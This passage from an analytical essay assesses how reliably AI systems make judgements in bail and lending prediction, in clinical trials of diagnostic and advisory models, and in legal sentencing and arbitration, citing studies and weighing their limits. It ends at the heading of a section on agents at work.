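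Such estimates are hard to check because courts see outcomes only for the option they chose. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers can partly get around this when judges differ in strictness but see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 people out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers have the model choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 that it would have jailed. They know what the other 80 did, so they can compare them with the strict judge's 80. This doesn't work for people even the lenient judge jailed, because there is no record of what they would have done if released. A bank that has never lent to a certain kind of customer has the same gap in its records.

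In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue against using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then using those predictions to make decisions about them. Accuracy is not enough to justify this if the model predicts the wrong thing. For instance, a court cares about crime, but its records show arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. A better model would predict arrests more accurately, including the ones that reflect patrol routes.

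Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose one defendant has a 60 percent chance of missing court whatever anyone does, while another has a 40 percent chance that would drop to 10 percent with a reminder and a lift. An accurate model ranks the first as riskier, but the court would achieve more by helping the second. Acting on a wrong prediction can also make it look right. If a bank charges a borrower more because a model rated her a bad risk, the higher payments may cause her to default.

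Most of these objections also apply to human judges and loan officers, who make predictions from imperfect records and rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently. These objections are therefore stronger arguments against basing a decision on a prediction at all than for leaving the prediction to a person. One difference is that an automated system can repeat the same mistake across many more cases, as Robodebt did.

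A decision-maker needs a forecast for each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses an election to show how this differs from ordinary forecasting. A party may be more likely to win when the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory doesn't show that electing it caused the problem. About a year before that post, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another happens. Its researchers are now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

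### Which limits better models can reduce

Better models should reduce the learning error. Lundberg and colleagues argue that with thousands of variables, learning requires either a vast number of cases or vast outside knowledge, and they saw no evidence that experts had such knowledge about how lives unfold. A language model has outside knowledge from its training data, but it is not yet clear whether that knowledge is good enough to help predict outcomes such as eviction. Conditional forecasting should also improve, though the experts Astral Codex Ten consulted expected gradual progress.

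Richer data could reduce the part of the irreducible error that comes from things nobody recorded, such as Lola's neighbour. But each additional variable gives a model more to learn, so total error may rise unless the number of cases grows too. Collecting such details about every family would also be intrusive, and many people would reasonably refuse.

A model's data cannot include events that happen after it makes a prediction, such as a death. Institutions can reduce this problem by forecasting over shorter periods and updating often. A school that checked Charles's grades every month would not have needed a six-year prediction. Weather forecasting has a similar limit, because chaos in the atmosphere makes forecasts no better than chance after about 15 days. Nobody knows how far ahead most human affairs can be predicted, and AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test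 their forecasts over several years.

Even a perfect forecasting model would not fix missing outcomes or poor proxies. Courts and banks would have to vary some decisions deliberately to see what happens under the other option, and people would have to choose a better target than arrests. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and competent judges can disagree about that even when they agree on the estimate. If a model correctly estimates that one in ten defendants in a group will commit a crime if released, jailing the whole group locks up nine people who would not have committed a crime for every one who would have.

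## Medical experiments: AI alone, doctors with AI, and patients with AI

Courts and banks see only the outcome of the option they chose. Medical researchers can avoid this problem by giving doctors and an AI system the same case, or by randomly assigning clinicians to work with or without AI. Their experiments range from written cases to trials in working clinics. AI's advantage tends to shrink as the experiments get closer to real patients, although breast screening is an important exception.

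### Written cases

In 2024, Goh and colleagues asked 50 generalist doctors to diagnose six patients from written case histories. Half the doctors could consult GPT-4, and the other half had only conventional resources. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a similar trial with 92 doctors and five cases about management (choosing tests and treatments and balancing their risks). In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave both sets of cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. The table shows median scores out of 100.

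| Cases | Doctors without AI | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | o1-preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (six cases) | 74 | 76 | 92 | 97 |
| Management (five cases) | 34 | 41 | 42 | 89 |

The difference between o1-preview and GPT-4 on diagnosis could easily be due to chance, but o1-preview's lead on management was clear, with a 95 percent interval of 29 to 53 points. Management leaves more room for judgement than diagnosis, so this is some evidence against the view that AI's judgement improves more slowly than its other skills. But there were only five cases, and a panel of 25 experts had settled what a good answer should contain. Practising doctors scored 34 out of 100, so the marking may have rewarded thoroughness as much as judgement, and a language model can easily write a thorough answer.

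Brodeur and colleagues also compared the models with 553 practitioners who had estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test. The practitioners' estimates varied much more than the models' did. This favours AI on consistency, but less than it seems to, because one doctor's repeated answers to the same question would probably vary less than the answers of hundreds of different doctors.

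Their most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Two experienced doctors and o1, the successor to o1-preview, each listed possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and could seldom tell. At triage, when a patient has just arrived, o1's list contained the right diagnosis or something very close for 67 percent of patients, compared with 55 and 50 percent for the two doctors. By admission to a ward, the figures were 82 percent for o1 and 79 and 70 percent for the doctors, and the difference was no longer statistically clear.

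AI therefore had its biggest lead when the least information was available. However, the doctors in the experiment could read only the record. A doctor at triage can also see that a patient is grey and sweating, so the text-only format probably handicapped the doctors more than the model.

The press release presented these results as showing that the model outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objects in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often about how urgently to treat someone and where to send them. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, thinks the model would probably have done less well with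 the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026). If he is right, both complexity and nuance still limit what the model can do.

Companies have since claimed larger leads for AI. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's tool, which simulates a panel of clinical experts, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. General physicians would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist, so specialists would be a fairer comparison.

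### Counting harmful recommendations

An AI system can name the right disease and still recommend something dangerous. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested for this with 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated every plausible action in each case. The researchers gave the cases to 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. An error could be either recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one, and the researchers counted it as severe only if all three doctors had rated it so.

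The systems made severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, with the clinical tools having the lowest rates. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a critical test. Doing nothing would have counted as a severe error in 37 percent of cases, so every system was better than no advice.

These percentages do not estimate how many patients would be harmed. A program graded the answers and often counted advice as missing when it was only implied. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, and it may not have been clear that the question covered these. Omissions matter more when a decision is delegated to the system, though, because no doctor reads the plan and adds a missing test before the system acts on it.

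Wu and colleagues also changed details that specialists had judged irrelevant to the right advice, such as an item in the patient's medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases. Real records contain many such details, so a system's score on one tidy version of a case probably overstates how reliable it would be in a hospital.

### Consultations with real patients

A written case already contains the facts, but in a consultation the system has to get them from the patient. Google built AMIE, which is based on its Gemini models, to do this by text chat. In earlier tests with actors playing patients, AMIE's diagnostic reasoning was as good as that of primary care doctors and sometimes better.

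*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a supervising doctor watched and could stop the conversation. AMIE asked about symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses. The doctor who would see the patient received the transcript. AMIE also wrote a management plan, but only the researchers saw it.

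The supervisors never had to stop any of the hundred conversations, but the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be about 3 percent. They interjected three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Eight weeks later, the researchers reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had included the final diagnosis in its list for 90 percent of them and put it first for 56 percent.

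Doctors who did not know which plans were AMIE's rated its diagnoses and plans about as good as the clinic's, with no clear difference in safety. They judged the clinic's plans more practical and better value for money. A practical plan has to suit what the clinic can offer and what the patient will tolerate, and AMIE may have known too little about either.

The comparison was uneven. The clinic's doctors could examine the patient, and many had read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. But AMIE may also have had an advantage. No diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so if AMIE's suggestions influenced their doctors' diagnoses, AMIE would look more accurate than it was.

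The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Two patients had to withdraw during the chat because they really wanted to discuss something other than the reason they had given when booking. One had a pregnancy-related concern and the other a mental health concern. Both concerns emerged in conversation with AMIE, which is mildly encouraging because finding out why a patient has really come is one of the more nuanced parts of a doctor's job. But the study did not test what AMIE would have done next.

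### Trials in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed by clinical officers who see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do. Its AI Consult tool uses a language model to check the officers' notes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians had to ask the first version for advice and used it in only about 60 percent of visits. Penda then rebuilt it to run in the background at set points in every visit.

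The first results were promising. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* describes a study of nearly 40,000 visits that Penda and OpenAI published in July 2025. The AI tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16 percent and treatment errors by 13 percent.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. Researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool, which used GPT-4o, and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of visits with AI and 2.0 percent without, according to ReachMD, which also reports better documentation and treatment planning in the AI group.

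Decisions that were better on paper therefore did not measurably improve health. One reason may be that treatment seldom failed in either group. If the groups were equal in size, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with AI to about 0.8 more. Accounting for each officer treating many patients would make it somewhat wider. The range includes a relative reduction of nearly a fifth in failures, which would be worthwhile, but also a larger increase.

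Two weeks is also too short to capture some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credits AI Consult for her referral of an infant with a heart murmur, which she says she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. Finding such a defect early could help the child greatly, even if it didn't prevent a treatment failure within two weeks.

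### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence comes from a much narrower decision. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to one in which AI software first scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

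The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* gives a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 95 percent interval for this 12 percent reduction runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase, so the difference could be due to chance, although AusDoc attributes it to the software in its headline. The researchers set out to show only that AI-supported reading was not more than 20 percent worse, and they narrowly succeeded.

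Other results favoured AI more clearly. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent for the standard procedure, and was equally good at clearing healthy women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises an earlier analysis, which found that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

The software's score determined whether one radiologist or two read each scan, so that decision was delegated to the software. Delegating it was safe because the software did the same task on the same kind of image every time, a radiologist still read every scan, and most mistakes would become apparent within a couple of years. Few decisions about a patient's treatment have all these features, so MASAI supports the reliability claim for a narrow, checkable decision but provides little evidence about nuanced ones.

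### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients often consult a chatbot without a clinician. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well 1,298 people in Britain could assess medical problems with a chatbot's help. Each participant read a description of a medical problem as if it were happening to them at home. They then named conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants had to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use any method, and most relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

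Given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. Participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent of cases, worse than the control group. The models alone chose the best course of action 56.3 percent of the time. Participants using them did so less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as the control group.

Part of the loss occurred because people did not tell the model enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only some of the relevant facts. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73 percent of the time, well below their rate when given the full description.

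Participants also missed correct suggestions from the models. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were right. Participants gave an average of 1.3 in their answers, and 39 percent of those were right, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Someone who doesn't already know which symptoms matter has little basis for choosing between two plausible diseases.

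The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without people did not predict these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using the models, and any forecast based on those scores would have been far too optimistic. When Bean and colleagues used another language model to play the patient, the results were better than with real people.

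These three models are old by the standards of late 2026. The problem may also be easier to fix than a lack of medical knowledge. AMIE asks questions, looks for gaps in the patient's account and checks its summary with them before suggesting a diagnosis. Its results in Boston suggest that this approach can recover much of what people leave out. But those were real patients describing their own symptoms, and a doctor's appointment followed, so the study does not show how well they would have chosen between calling an ambulance and resting at home.

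### How well people review AI's decisions

The usual remedy for AI's mistakes is to have a person check its output, accepting the good advice and rejecting the bad. Automation bias makes bad advice harder to reject. People who have seen a system be right many times tend to stop looking for its errors, so a more accurate system can be harder to supervise.

Wrong advice from an AI can mislead even experienced doctors. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but less than half the time when it was wrong. The least experienced gave the correct rating only about 20 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

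Doctors also fail to take good advice. In the diagnostic trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92, yet access to it raised the doctors' median score by only two points. In 2026, Wu and colleagues tested a much better model by asking 101 doctors to write management plans for six cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The doctors did better with access to AI but still scored below many AI systems working alone.

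The transcripts show why. Doctors who used GPT-5.4 exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case, and they often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own answers or GPT-5.4's. The doctors and the model made different mistakes, which makes review worthwhile in principle.

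This pattern extends beyond medicine. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, though they usually did better than people without AI. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

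If that holds, human review will add less to average performance as AI improves, and institutions will have more reason to remove it. Removing it could be a mistake even if average performance improves. A reviewer who wrongly overrules a few good decisions each week, with little harm, may be worth keeping if she also stops one fatal prescription a year. Most of these experiments involve too few cases to show whether reviewers catch such rare, serious errors.

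Mistakes can also spread from the doctor to the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models on cases that included a clinician's misleading reasoning. The models made worse diagnoses and repeated harmful next steps that the clinician had proposed. Asking a model about the same case several times and keeping only the steps that appeared in most of its answers reduced the problem. For 10 of the models, this would have removed every step repeated from the clinician that could have killed the patient.

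A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore get the model's answer before giving it the doctor's view. It would also be sensible for the doctor to form a provisional view before seeing the model's answer, though that takes time that AI is supposed to save.

Review seems to help most when the reviewer has information the system lacks. A doctor who has examined a patient is better able to correct a plan based on a text chat than a doctor who has read only the chat. It also helps if the reviewer makes different kinds of mistakes from the system. Wu and colleagues found that models reviewing another model's advice produced scores 2.6 points higher than models reviewing their own, although the gain depended on having a strong model do the final review.

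Finally, review works better when the procedure directs people's attention to the right cases. MASAI sent the riskiest scans to two radiologists, which was possible because the software ranked scans well. Most agents in the Princeton tests, by contrast, were poor at telling their successes from their failures. Penda's first version suggests that review also has to be part of the routine, since clinicians skipped the tool in about 40 percent of visits when they had to ask for it.

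### Rare dangers, late harms and patients' wishes

Dangerous conditions that look harmless are among the most important for a doctor to catch, but the experiments include few of them. Brodeur and colleagues used 18 written cases to measure what share of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared in each list of possible diagnoses. The median for o1-preview was 92 percent, not significantly better than for GPT-4 or doctors. Greater skill at hard diagnoses had not produced a clear gain on the most dangerous ones, though with only 18 cases, a real gain could easily have gone undetected.

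Finding late harms would also require longer follow-up. The Kenyan trial tracked treatment failures for 14 days, and the AMIE researchers checked records after eight weeks. Even MASAI has so far reported only cancers, not deaths. Most of the extra cancers that AI helped to find were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That suggests a real benefit, but screening can also find cancers that would never have caused trouble, and it takes many years to learn how often that happened.

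None of these experiments measured whether a decision respected the patient's wishes, which mattered in one case from *First, do NOHARM*. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had recovered from a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion and wished to continue the treatment. Her next dose was two weeks away. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling it and referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, described trying again cautiously as reasonable, given her wishes and the lack of alternatives.

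Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one. It probably is on medical grounds, since guidance is to stop the drug after such a severe reaction. But someone with advanced cancer might reasonably accept a risk that her doctors would not, and the specialists who rated the options were told to consider only medical harm. Either plan could be right, depending on what the patient understood about the risk and how much she valued the extra chance of living longer. Researchers would have to ask her about both to find out whether a system handles such a choice well.

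## Legal judgement: testing decisions that have no answer key

Researchers can ask a patient whether a treatment plan respects their wishes, but a court ruling often has no such check, and competent judges can reach opposite results in the same case. Unless a ruling depends on a prediction, as bail decisions do, researchers have to measure agreement with a panel of judges, fidelity to a rule, equal treatment of like cases, or acceptance by the parties instead of accuracy.

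A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a tribunal's rules require it to reject any appeal that arrives more than 28 days after the original decision. Ten appeals arrive late, eight because the applicants forgot the deadline and two because the applicants were unconscious in hospital. A panel of judges would reject the eight and, by a majority, hear the two.

| System | Follows the rule's wording | Agrees with the panel's majority | Gives the applicant what they asked for |
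|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all ten | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hears only the two hospital patients | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Hears all ten | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

All three systems could repeat their decisions perfectly. Whether they treat like cases alike is harder to say, because the judges disagree about whether an unconscious person's late appeal is like a forgetful person's. The last column is also a crude measure of acceptance, since the other side in each dispute would want the opposite result, and people sometimes accept losing if they think someone listened to them.

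Researchers can easily mistake closeness to one of these substitutes for accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence for a crime, so it uses the average of several judges' sentences instead. Every language model came closer to that average than the judges did, and the paper suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

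But suppose five judges would give the same burglar 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months. The average is 12, and the judges' sentences differ from it by 3.6 months on average. A system that gives every burglar 14 months differs from that average by only two, although it ignores everything about the burglar except the offence. The study is better evidence that models are uniform, which has some value, since a sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is free that day. It can't show that the average is right, because if all the judges are too harsh on young men, their average will be too harsh as well.

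### A war-crimes appeal

The best-known comparison of an AI with judges reuses an older experiment. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 32 US federal judges to decide a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. They altered the case to vary whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with a precedent. The precedent was weak, so judges had some room not to follow it. Each judge spent 55 minutes on the case.

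Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same materials to GPT-4o in *Judge AI*. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, the opposite of the pattern among the judges. Law students in the same experiment had also followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like the judges, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed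 them as legally irrelevant.

The difference between the model and the judges is striking, but the evidence on judges comes from one case, with about 16 judges per defendant. The failed prompts also don't show that the model could never weigh such facts. Posner and Saran's summary, which Claude drafted and they lightly edited, attributes the behaviour to the model's architecture. A few unsuccessful instructions to a single model are weak evidence for that, since its training could equally be the cause.

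### Rules and standards

In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested newer models on a more ordinary dispute. They took the case from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a lawsuit over a car accident. Each judge sat in an imaginary court in Wyoming or South Dakota and had to choose whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. The choice affected whether the law capped the damages.

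The experiment compared a rule, which settles such a choice by a fixed test, with a standard, which leaves more to the judge. Under a typical standard, the judge decides which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Spamann and Klerman (2023) explain that critics had predicted standards would let judges decide in biased ways. The third variation was whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

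Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. They also found no evidence that sympathy mattered, whereas it had a large effect in the war-crimes case. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result in every condition, under both the rule and the standard.

That perfect score depends on Posner and Saran counting any departure from the law as an error. They admit that under a standard, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using discretion that the standard allows. The models' success with the rule is therefore the clearer result. A score of 100 percent with the standard is possible only if someone has decided beforehand which answer is right, and no one can do that for a case on which competent judges disagree.

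### Virtue or lack of nuance?

There is a good argument that the models behaved better than the judges. People who follow the law need to be able to predict what a court will do, and an unlikeable defendant is entitled to the same reading of a statute as a likeable one. Kieffaber (2025) recalls that after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, people began to ask whether every field is just chess with a different number of squares and rules. Some parts of the law are fairly close to that. If a rule requires judges to apply the law of the state where an accident happened, a judge who applies the other state's law has made a mistake, even if the motive was kind.

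The opposing argument is that the judges were exercising judgement when they departed from the rules. Legislators can't foresee every case, so somebody has to notice when a rule produces a result it was never meant to produce. In a lecture in April 2026, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner pointed to the resemblance between the models and law students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The comparison isn't decisive, because students lack many kinds of experience, and a model that shares one of their habits doesn't necessarily share their other weaknesses.

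The car accident supports this second argument better than the war-crimes appeal does. In an earlier draft of their paper, Klerman and Spamann (2021) reported that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Since sympathy for either party had no visible effect, those judges may have shared a view that injured people should be fully compensated. That looks more like judgement than favouritism, although a legislature that passed a cap could fairly object. The war-crimes appeal concerned a point of law. It is hard to see why a likeable defendant should get a different answer, and none of the judges defended that difference in writing.

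Applying the law strictly can require considering a defendant's circumstances. At sentencing, judges usually have to consider them by law, so a system that disregarded a burglar's age or remorse would be breaking the rules as well as lacking nuance.

### Which way newer models err

Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, tried to distinguish too much rigidity from too little. They collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each, lawyers wrote out three judgments: the court's actual one, one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and one that argued from grounds the law did not support. The researchers then checked which judgment each model's outcome most closely matched in type of penalty and length of sentence.

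GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's judgment in 120 of the 128 evaluation cases, and seven of its eight misses were closest to the rigid version. Across four commercial models, 39 of 53 misses were closest to the rigid version. Three models that anyone can download did worse, and their misses were mostly closest to the unsupported version (125 of 185). The commercial models' rigid misses fit the formalism that Posner and Saran observed. The results also suggest that the best models now take circumstances into account far more often than they ignore them, whereas GPT-4o never took them into account in the war-crimes case.

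GPT-5.6 gave exactly the court's sentence in 109 of the 128 cases, but judges disagree about sentences too much for good judgement alone to explain that. All the cases had publicly released recordings or footage, so the model may have seen some of them in training, even though the researchers changed the names. The precedents and other material supplied with each case may also have narrowed the range of plausible sentences. The comparison covers only outcomes, so a model could get full marks for a sentence it reached by poor reasoning.

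Tu and colleagues also built software that gave a weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, lessons from how courts had treated similar circumstances. With the full software, 12 of the model's 19 misses were closest to the rigid version, and removing the lessons shifted its misses further in that direction. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to doubt that a model's architecture determines its formalism.

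### The critics' replies

Some critics think the experiments test the wrong thing. In the United States, the debate grew after Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, consulted a language model about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls this sort of practice "Potemkin interpretation", an attractive front with nothing behind it. The Laboratorium's *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025), a blog post introducing the article, describes the experimental results that favour the practice as "brittle and arbitrary".

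Some evidence supports the charge that language models are brittle. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi put five legal questions to ChatGPT, rephrasing each 2,000 times, and the answers changed with the wording. *Silicon Formalism* doesn't contradict this, because Posner and Saran changed the facts of a case, not the phrasing of a question. A model can respond correctly to every legally relevant fact in a case and still give a different answer when a lawyer rewords the question. This weakens the hope that language models can take the judge's subjective choices out of legal interpretation, since someone still has to choose how to word the question. Pruss and Allen also reject that hope in *Against AI Jurisprudence*.

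Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* raises an objection that better scores would not answer. Even an AI that perfectly predicted a good judge's ruling would be unfit to replace the judge, because it would reach the ruling through correlations in legal texts and not through the kind of reasons that a valid decision needs. This objection relies on the same premise as Weizenbaum's second argument, that how a decision is made matters as well as what is decided. The war-crimes experiment makes it harder to draw a sharp line between judges and machines on that basis, since the judges' written reasons left out the factor that apparently influenced them.

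Posner draws a different lesson from that omission. Language models learn law from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions and leave out much of what influenced the judges. A model trained on those opinions may therefore follow the official reasoning more faithfully than the judges who wrote it. He also doubts that a model's stated reasons drive its rulings, and he thinks courts depend on institutions that would be hard to reproduce. He says "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case is so close it could go either way.

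### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

Private arbitration has moved faster than the courts. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit organisation that resolves disputes outside court, has offered an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes. Gowling WLG, a law firm, notes that both parties must opt in and that the case must be decided on documents alone. This restriction removes a good deal of nuance. Mayer Brown (2025) points out that it excludes every case that depends on whether a witness is believable.

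Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* and National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describe how a case proceeds. The claimant files and pays $2,500, the other side has ten business days to respond, and both then submit their arguments and evidence. The software summarises the claims and evidence, and the parties check and comment on the summary. A human arbitrator, whom either party can reject, reviews the summary and comments and confirms the structure for the legal analysis. The software then writes the analysis and a draft award, which can include damages and legal fees. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before issuing the award.

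This is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, where a person's approval can become a formality. According to Mondaq's article, the AAA had not published firm guidance on how thoroughly the arbitrator must review the draft. The fee has to cover administration as well as the arbitrator's pay, so it won't pay for many hours of reading. The lack of guidance and the limited reading time are a real weakness, given how often doctors accept wrong advice from software.

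The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards. The lawyer Omer Er warns in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* that this could entrench past biases and suppress new arguments. He still considers low- to mid-value construction claims a sensible place to start. These claims tend to follow predictable patterns, so imitating past awards may serve the parties well.

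There is little evidence yet about how well the system performs. The AAA says early tests suggest savings of 35 to 45 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time, but it does not appear to have published how many cases the system has handled or how often the human arbitrator changed the result. In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a simulator that uses the same reasoning to give one party a non-binding prediction, and extended it to other commercial disputes. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reported in May that the AI arbitrator would cover more types of dispute later in the year, though the AAA still considered it unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complex factual issues.

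Acceptance is easier to measure than quality, but it can mislead too. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey which found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. Using AI may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to use it. A better test would be to give a sample of the AAA's cases to a second arbitrator who never sees the draft, then compare the two awards.

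### Telling judgement from imitation

A system can often agree with courts just by imitating their usual result. If courts reach that result in 90 cases out of 100, a system that always gives it will agree with them 90 percent of the time without using any of the facts that distinguish the other ten. Tests should use cases like those ten, preferably with rulings issued after the model's training ended.

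Researchers can also write cases in which a rule's wording and its purpose conflict. One example in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) is a rule against shoes in a flat, introduced to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand-new shoes breaks the rule as worded but doesn't defeat its purpose. If the owner had instead introduced the rule because the neighbours downstairs complained about noise, the new shoes would defeat its purpose too, so a system that understands the rule should be more likely to find a violation. Its answer should stay the same if the shoes are red instead of black. A system that passes many such pairs is responding to the details that matter. Passing by copying typical rulings is harder, especially if the researchers invent the rules and no rulings exist.

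The same study reports that a model's answers to such questions vary less than people's. Low variation is welcome when a case has a clear answer, but when people split 60 to 40, a system that always gives the same answer with no sign of doubt fails to show that the case is close.

Evaluators can also remove the fact that a system names as decisive and see whether its ruling changes. If the ruling never changes, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one. Another test is to vary the advocacy, because a good judge should respond to a stronger argument but not to one that is merely better written. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable method, in which 20 model configurations judge the same prompts.

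Human judges would have to take all these tests too, because some judges would fail them. This would take a lot of their time. Klerman and Spamann needed about 51 hours from federal judges to test eight versions of a single car accident case.

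## Agents at work: success rates, growing autonomy and reported failures

Experiments with doctors and judges are small because experts' time is expensive. Companies whose staff hand work to AI agents every day collect far larger records, which cover tasks that people wanted done. But nobody chose those tasks to make a fair test, and outsiders usually see only the totals a company decides to publish.

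### OpenAI's record of its own research

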